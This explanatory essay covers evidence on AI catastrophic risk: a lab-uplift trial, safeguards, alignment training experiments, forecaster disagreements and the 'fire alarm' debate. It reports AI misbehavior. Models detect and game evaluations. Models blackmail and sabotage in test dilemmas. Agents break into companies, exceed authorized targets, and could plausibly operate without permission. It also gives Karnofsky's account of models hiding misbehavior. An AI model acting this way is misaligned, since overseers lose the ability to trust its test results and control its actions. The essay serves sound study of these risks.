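A small rise in average test scores can hide a large rise in what a model can accomplish. Suppose a project needs both technical skill and good judgment, and a model has a 90% chance of supplying the skill but only a 10% chance of supplying the judgment. If the two are independent, the project succeeds 9% of the time. With a later model that has the same skill and an 80% chance of good judgment, it succeeds 72% of the time. If nine of the developer's ten tests measure skill and one measures judgment, the average score rises only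 from 82% to 89%, which looks like another modest improvement. A team that supplied the judgment itself could succeed with the older model.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that developers commit in advance to several warning levels below the final threshold, each with a result that triggers stronger measures. If there is only a final threshold, developers can point to any missing piece to argue that a model hasn't reached it. The lower levels would require them to justify not acting on partial evidence. In the crop exercise, for instance, a developer could have promised to act if graders couldn't tell specialists from generalists. Lower levels would still require human judgment, and a poorly chosen test would give a poor warning at any level, but setting them in advance would answer Mowshowitz's question about which number matters.

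### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

Studies of uplift measure what people achieve with a model rather than how the model scores on a test. The largest public attempt to do this in a biology laboratory is a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Each had 39 four-hour sessions. The trial used a harmless virus.

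The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Neither group received a protocol or guidance on which materials to choose. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August. They ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so the filters can't explain the result.

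Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the easiest of the three tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the language model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The language model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the language model group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that a language model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

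The participants' records suggest why the benefit was so small. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners couldn't spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did not do better. Over the eight weeks, those with access to the models came to think less of them, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

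The trial does not prove that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language model group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The likelihood ratio gives a rough measure of how strong the evidence from the main result is. Nine people finished, four of them with language models. If the models had no effect, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group, and a split of four to five had a probability of about 25%. If the models doubled the chance of finishing, two-thirds of finishers should have come from the language model group, and the same split had a probability of about 10%. The result is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely if the models had no effect as if they doubled the chance of finishing. Someone who began undecided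 between these two possibilities should end up about 70% confident that there was no effect. The evidence against a tripling is stronger, since the result is about 6 times as likely if the models had no effect.

The trial provides even less evidence about the models of late 2026. Better models can stop suggesting the wrong sequences and materials, but if they only write text, they may not help much more than their predecessors did with a beginner's poor manual technique. Beginners may also get better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

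In the 2025 trial, beginners gained little in the laboratory from using language models, even though such models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks. Mythos 5.1's score on virology questions, more than twice the experts' average, therefore doesn't by itself show that a beginner could make a weapon with it. Settling the matter would take a new trial with current models and more participants. The 2025 trial took eight weeks, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within seven weeks of each other, so a new trial would probably produce results for a model that Anthropic had already replaced.

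### Why ability alone is not danger

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not say how much harm to expect. Someone has to want to do the harm and get past the safeguards. A simple estimate of the attacks a model adds is

added attacks = attempts × share who get past the safeguards × increase in the chance of success

A more capable model can be less dangerous if its safeguards are sufficiently stronger. Suppose 100 groups attempt an attack, and a model would raise each group's chance of success from 1% to 2%. Without safeguards, the model adds one successful attack on average. If safeguards stop 90 of the groups from getting its help, it adds 0.1. A successor that would raise the chance from 1% to 4% adds only 0.09 if its safeguards stop 97 of the groups. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

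Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. A threshold based on ability would rate the two as equally dangerous, so Anthropic's releases depend on also considering safeguards and access. The arrangement works only if the safeguards hold and Anthropic can tell which organizations to trust.

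It is hard to tell whom to trust in biology because harmful and useful research can look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A request for help with such work could come from a drug company or from someone who wants a poison. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 the company said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support weapons development. Such cases show that people attempt misuse, which testing a model cannot show, but they don't show how far those people would have got.

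When the danger comes from the model itself, as in the 2026 break-ins at real companies, its own propensity takes the place of a user's intent. METR considered ability, motive and oversight together in its Frontier Risk Report. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating without permission on a small scale, but could not have kept a large operation hidden or running if the company had seriously tried to find and stop it.

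## Forecasting whether stronger AI would help or harm

Capability thresholds and measures of progress describe what a model can do. Whether the outcome will be good also depends on something they don't measure:

chance of catastrophe = chance that very strong AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that very strong AI arrives by 2040 and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 5%. News of progress can raise the 50%, but even certainty that such AI will arrive by then would raise the overall risk only to 10%, unless a faster arrival also left people less prepared. To justify a higher estimate, the official would need evidence about what very strong systems would do and how people would use them.

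### The same skill in different hands

A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and both sides have an equally good AI system that finds each flaw with the same probability, independently of what the other side finds.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws attackers find if nobody has made repairs | Flaws attackers find if defenders searched and made repairs first |
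|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

Going from 10% to 50% helps attackers whether or not the software has been repaired. Going from 50% to 90% hurts them if it has been repaired but still helps them if it hasn't. So the effect of a better model depends on how fast companies install repairs, which no test of the model measures. Even the last row is not entirely reassuring, because an attacker may need only one flaw.

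Defenders in biology can't respond as fast, since a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. The skills for helping and harming overlap just as much. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described a drug-design system that normally avoided toxic molecules. They changed it to seek toxicity, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the molecules, so the experiment showed only how easily someone could redirect the design step. The 2025 trial with laboratory novices measured only how much AI helps a possible attacker. Neither study estimated how many lives the same abilities might save.

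### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. On this view, which he called the *orthogonality thesis*, a sufficiently intelligent system would not necessarily be good, though some people hope it would. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A system could be superb at all three and have manufacturing paperclips as its only final goal.

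In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. A system could be skilled at pursuing any fixed goal, but that skill may not be enough to outwit humanity in every field. General intelligence might be enough, but a system with general intelligence could also think about whether its goal was worth pursuing.

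The disagreement is about whether a system that can question a goal would also tend to give it up. People can understand that something is cruel and do it anyway, so the objection gives little assurance that an intelligent system would be safe. But Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't show that bad goals are likely, especially in models that learn a great deal about human values from human writing. Behavior can also improve along with capability. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than its predecessor and went beyond its authorized targets less often.

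### Whether good behavior carries over

Developers try to train models to behave well, then test whether the training worked. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives four reasons why a model could pass those tests and still be dangerous.

- The Lance Armstrong problem: a model that behaves well looks the same as one that is good at hiding its misbehavior. Armstrong seemed unusually clean for a professional cyclist while running a sophisticated doping operation.
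- The King Lear problem: a model may behave well while people control it and differently once they don't. Lear had to judge his daughters before he gave them power over him.
- The lab mice problem: current models may be too limited to show the behavior that researchers need to study.
- The first contact problem: nobody has any experience with systems vastly more capable than people.

Karnofsky imagines a company that trains its models against each bad behavior it finds. Reported incidents become rare, especially in the most capable models. One employee concludes from this trend that a large enough model will never cause an incident. Another replies that the models may be getting better at avoiding detection. A falling count fits both explanations, so the company needs other evidence to tell them apart.

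Anthropic encountered a mild form of the Armstrong problem when Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on tests for misaligned behavior. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains that the model had detected that it was being tested. Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes a related failure. Evans tried to repair models with harmful training by mixing in good data, training them further, or giving an innocent explanation for the bad examples. The models then seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but they often misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the harmful training.

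Reading a model's written reasoning used to offer a partial check. Anthropic's researchers increasingly worry that this check will weaken because models do more of their thinking without writing it down, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at thinking this way than earlier Claude models. The team is therefore putting more work into directly inspecting the activity inside a model.

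The Lear problem would remain even if every test were honest. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" for situations in which a system could go rogue and succeed. Developers can't risk letting a system fail in such a situation, so they have to train and test it in safe ones and hope that its good behavior carries over to the first dangerous one.

### What alignment training has taught models so far

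Anthropic has tested how far good behavior carries over from one kind of situation to another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it still chose the unethical option in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

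| Extra training | Average rate of misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Conversations advising people about their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice conversations worked as well as the larger set of dilemmas while using about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the model was only advising a person who faced the dilemma. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about those values, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

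Training on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior in broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Judged by the blackmail test alone, the two models would have seemed about equally safe.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can learn different values, depending on the documents about their intended behavior that they were trained on earlier. So a developer can't tell from the alignment examples alone what values a model will learn.

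These experiments mostly test transfer from one situation to another, while Karnofsky asks about transfer from weaker systems to much stronger ones. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence on whether their methods will keep working as models grow. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides a little evidence on this. AI agents developed fixes for ten failures, such as deception and flattery, and the best fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But public tests already existed for all ten failures, and the larger models were not beyond human understanding.

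By December, Lindsey's view was less encouraging than the May results. He writes that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice conversations, because Kutasov and colleagues found that how far good behavior carried over depended on the kind of training. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did little to improve behavior elsewhere.

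Good behavior today is therefore some evidence about future AI, but people who agree on how well current models behave can still disagree about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considered most models of the time "pretty well aligned". He would probably have chosen the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person, but he was still very worried about later models.

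### Skeptics and worried experts look for a test

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI and asked them to find out why. The institute published the results in March 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The 11 skeptics were nine *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and two experts on AI or its risks. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and members of the effective altruism community referred them. This concerned group was not a representative sample of AI experts.

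For eight weeks, the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
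| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, including extinction, a large loss of population or very low well-being | 30% | 40% |

Many participants said the arguments had not caused even these small changes. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, equivalent to almost eight independent results that each have a likelihood ratio of 2.

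The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

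Yet the institute expected one of the best of these questions to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. A positive answer could even widen the gap. If a skeptic's estimate rose from 0.12% to 0.36% and a concerned participant's rose from 20% to 22%, the gap in percentage points would grow even though the skeptic's estimate had tripled. Both sides can cite METR's 2026 conclusion that agents could plausibly start a small unauthorized operation but not sustain a large one against serious opposition.

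Other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which people often debate, were weak cruxes for both groups.

The table helps explain why progress mattered so little. Both sides already thought that very capable AI was about 90% likely by 2100. If they had become certain of it and nothing else had changed, the concerned group's forecast would have risen only from 20% to about 23%, and the skeptics' from 0.12% to about 0.13%. The two sides disagreed about how soon AI would then far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

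They also began from different precedents. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived. For both sides, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers is reasonable if they have better information, but a group can also fail to change its view because everyone in it is waiting for the others.

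METR (2025) and the institute took a different approach, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow if AI reached hypothetical milestones. This separates disagreement about what a milestone would mean from disagreement about whether AI will reach it. But the answers are still forecasts, and no one can check them until AI reaches the milestones.

### Whether good forecasters know more about the danger

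A commenter on the collaboration argued that an argument that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records probably isn't a good one. The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked some of its forecasters' records. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers its 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts, in which 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

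| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The true figure must be much lower, because better language models caused all four. Across all 38 questions, including ones on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

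The institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their view of long-term risk. So the superforecasters' general record gives little reason to prefer their low estimates of catastrophe, and the experts' better record on AI gives little reason to prefer higher ones. The tournament tested predictions over about three years, but the disputed predictions run to 2100 and concern an event that has never happened.

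The institute also runs a regular panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about a 6% chance in any one year. A year later, AI helped to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

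Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. An early version of Claude Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on METR's test before the survey closed. The institute defined AGI as affordable AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and expected it in 2050 if it did.

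Most of the panel's experts (57.5%) and superforecasters (69.8%) expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. But 68.4% of the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

These figures don't show how many panelists think catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who sees an 80% chance of great benefits and a 10% chance of disaster could truthfully choose "very positive" and still want much stricter safeguards. Experts also gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, but a change that large could be good or bad.

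### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, was much more pessimistic in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and people could no longer stop them. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

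His reason, according to Field's *Sock puppets* (2026), is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he puts the risk of a takeover within a year at about 10%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, the two figures imply roughly a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists.

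The one-in-three estimate is far from the panel's median date of 2050, so evidence about progress can help settle that part of the disagreement. Some of the panel's forecasts have already proved too slow, and a year without superintelligence would count against Christiano's. Neither outcome would provide much evidence about the 30% figure.

Christiano says the danger would be lower if governments forced a slowdown, though still "exceptionally high". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano called on companies to stop work on better algorithms immediately. Christiano told Patel that companies should wait until they can protect their models and research from theft. He also thinks no current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control, so a method with clearly better odds should lower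 his estimate of the danger.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think probabilities like Christiano's should not guide policy. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify such a number. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. There is also no tested theory for calculating the chance of one. That leaves personal judgment, and a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Even if a forecaster gave 0.1% to a hundred independent events that each really had a 1% chance, there would be a 37% chance that none happened and the mistake went unnoticed.

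This objection applies equally to the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, and it is a good reason not to base a law on either figure. But officials still have to choose how cautious to be, and any choice implies some view of the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by favoring *resilience*, meaning measures such as better cyber defenses that help whether or not the worst fears are justified.

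*AI as Normal Technology* gives reasons to expect a gentler outcome. It distinguishes inventing a method from building useful products and from adopting them, which can take decades because organizations have to change how they work. It predicts that people will keep control in the meantime, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to hand important work to unreliable systems. Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't slow AI research itself, so METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is harder to reconcile with this account than another benchmark record would be.

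In *Common Ground Between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who worked on the AI 2027 forecast, both sides agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved. They disagree mainly about how soon such a system will arrive, and measures of progress can help to settle that.

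### The case for large benefits

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. If so, for each year of delay, many people would die whom faster progress could have saved, and a forecast would need to weigh the benefits against the risks. But Amodei was describing what could happen if things go well, and he also takes the risks seriously, so the essay is not evidence that the dangers are small.

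The investor Marc Andreessen went further in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), calling the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error and arguing that AI is not alive and does not want anything. But a system can do harm without wanting anything in the human sense. The models that broke into companies in 2026 did it while trying to finish an exercise. Andreessen also complained that people who fear catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and can't say what would prove them wrong, but his essay offers no such test for his own optimism.

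The views of the superforecasters, the most optimistic group in the institute's 2026 survey, are easier to identify because nine of them made up most of the skeptical side in 2023. That side named two signs, which were progress in lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The break-ins of July 2026, two months after the survey closed, only partly fit the second sign, since Anthropic found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals beyond the exercise.

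## Why warning signs may not lead to action

Even if skeptics and worried experts both accepted a warning sign, people would act only if they were willing to do so in front of others and to accept the disadvantage if their rivals did nothing. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, argued that AGI will have no *fire alarm*, an event that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to act on a danger at once. He began with a 1968 psychology experiment.

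### The smoke-filled room

Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a small room, then released smoke through a vent and watched from behind a one-way mirror. The figures below come from a textbook chapter published by CNM, a college in New Mexico, and from Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Bystander Apathy*.

| Who was in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
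| One student | 75% |
| Three students | 38% (3 of 8 groups) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

If three students had decided independently, each as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it 98% of the time. Gizmodo describes students who waved smoke from their faces and rubbed their eyes as they sat with the actors. Those who stayed told the researchers afterward that they had not thought it was a fire. Many took it for steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all denied that the other people in the room had affected them.

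CNM's chapter explains the result mainly by *pluralistic ignorance*. Each student looks at the others to judge whether the smoke matters, sees calm faces, and concludes that it doesn't, while the others are doing the same.

Eight groups is a small sample, but a 2011 review of more than 100 studies, also described in the chapter, found that people do help less when others are present. The effect was weaker when the emergency was unmistakable. *Would I be helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) studied security camera footage of public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten, and usually three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). Each person in a crowd can therefore be less likely to help even though someone almost always does. But a street fight is hard to mistake for something harmless, while an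 AI result is usually more ambiguous, like the smoke.

### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm

Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who sit through smoke will walk out when an alarm rings. Yudkowsky attributes this to *common knowledge*. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. On this view, the students who sat through the smoke were afraid of embarrassment and mistook that fear for doubt about the fire.

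Yudkowsky predicted that no AI result short of AGI itself would lead people to act, because they would always be able to argue about what it meant. Major inventions can look distant even to the people about to make them. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and that work at the frontier always feels hard.

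At one conference, a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they tentatively suggested a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and AI scoring at least 80% on pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas. The best score on the puzzles was then 50% to 60%, and researchers reached about 70% within months.

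If no alarm is coming, people who plan to start work on safety once AGI is clearly near will start too late or never. Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Yudkowsky argued that if astronomers saw an alien fleet due to arrive in thirty years, nobody would put off thinking about it. People who delay also tend to delay again. MIRI found that donors who planned to give "next year" often had the same plan a year later.

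The historical examples show that the feeling that a technology is far off is poor evidence of whether it is. Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when flight really was decades away. The examples therefore remove one reason for waiting, but they don't show that AGI is close.

### What real fire alarms do

Katja Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts (2021), agreed with about half of this but rejected the part about alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors didn't leave even though a smoke alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when a fire warden told them to. Ten people died in the restaurant of a Manchester Woolworths during a fire in 1979. An evacuation expert said that some diners had smelled the smoke and heard the alarms but thought they had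 time to finish their meals.

When fire alarms work, Grace thinks they do so by waking people who are asleep and giving nervous people something to cite other than their own nerves. In a dormitory, people who stay inside also face unbearable noise and a confrontation with the university. None of these effects requires common knowledge, and most vary in degree. People worried about AI could already cite a survey Grace had helped run, in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

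Grace also looked for decisive moments in the history of other dangers and found few. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them. But a few scientists had already been worried enough to investigate. Biologists held the Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA after a few raised concerns, and some of their colleagues objected until the end. Hiroshima is the best candidate for a moment when the whole world saw a danger together, but Japan still had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

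In Grace's alternative, people respond to a possible fire gradually. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person agrees, and a third goes to look. Embarrassment slows this down but doesn't stop it, and each person who leaves makes it easier for the next. In a large society, those who have left and those who have stayed may become rival camps. A worried person can then conform by joining the worried camp, but the last holdouts become harder to persuade.

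She also questions what the experiment proves. There was no fire, so the groups that stayed put were right, and a group may judge danger better than one person because it has more information. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that groups are biased in general. It is a weaker objection to the original result, because the students could not have known that the smoke was harmless.

The most useful point in the reply is that people build fire alarms. Nobody shows fear by writing an evacuation policy months ahead or by obeying it later. Grace suggests choosing measurable benchmarks for AI early, getting respected institutions to agree on what to do when AI reaches them, and giving someone inside each company the power to stop a project, much like a fire warden. Anthropic's original promise to pause was roughly this kind of alarm, but the company withdrew it in February 2026. Because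 a developer can rewrite its own policy, this kind of alarm needs an authority outside the company.

Grace and Yudkowsky disagree more about the mechanism than about the outcome. Grace writes in a footnote that she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects that coordinated action will come too late.

### A list of possible alarms

In 2021, the blogger Peter McCluskey listed events that might serve as a fire alarm for AI and gave each a probability, though he admitted the numbers were guesses. By his strict standard, an event counted only if it would make about 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a book on AI alignment, did at the time.

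| Event | McCluskey's estimate | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers agree that AI is a near-term danger, and no major news organization denies it | 15% | Partly: senior scientists at rival companies have warned of it, but other prominent researchers disagree |
| AI assistants or workers cause conspicuous trouble | 30% that it sets off an alarm, 30% that it only makes news | Models broke into real companies, and many people called it a warning shot |
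| Malware that rewrites itself gets out of hand | 10% that it sets off an alarm, 60% that people don't focus on AI | The nearest case is the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded |
| AI passes people in one field after another, causing confusion about whether to be alarmed | 15% | Close to what has happened |

McCluskey also expected that enormous investments might alert people, but noted that many would see only a chance to make money. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic is now preparing to sell shares to the public and is telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Nobody has measured whether 90% of researchers are now that worried. McCluskey deliberately made no prediction about whether an alarm would reduce the danger.

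### When the warning is clear and the response is poor

In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect most warnings to be unclear. One reason is that nothing seems frightening once a real AI has done it. Another is that harm need not grow in proportion to ability, so they don't expect an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence to destroy a tenth of the planet.

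They also think people could draw the wrong conclusion from a clear disaster and speed up AI development. A superintelligence would leave no chance to recover, so any disaster that people survive and learn from will probably involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could argue that they must hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics.

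Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is COVID-19. Researchers still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have ended the riskiest experiments on viruses, but this work was still largely unrestricted in August 2025, and the subject had become more political. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, by contrast, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. A shock tends to empower people who already have a plan, even if the plan does not address the cause of the shock. This supports Grace's advice to prepare a response in advance, although Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt frontier development now.

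Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers can learn much from accidents. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could trace the likely cause because they understood every part of the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI companies mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behavior becomes rare. Anthropic went further by replaying its 2026 break-ins, but it could only suspect why some changes stopped the model and others didn't, so it was still far from finding a cause as specific as a faulty wire.

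### The calls to slow down in 2026

Within weeks of the breakout of OpenAI's models in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the broadest warning yet from inside the industry. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement and finds it hopeful that such a letter could get so much support.

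John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Yudkowsky described a fire alarm as serving nearly the same purpose. But the statement made it common knowledge only that people might someday need a way to slow down. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the request. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signers wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary.

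The statement also identifies an obstacle that the students in the smoke-filled room didn't face. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, while a student who leaves alone loses nothing. Even if every company knew about the danger, and knew that the others knew, each could still decide to continue. To stop, they would also need a way to check that their competitors had stopped.

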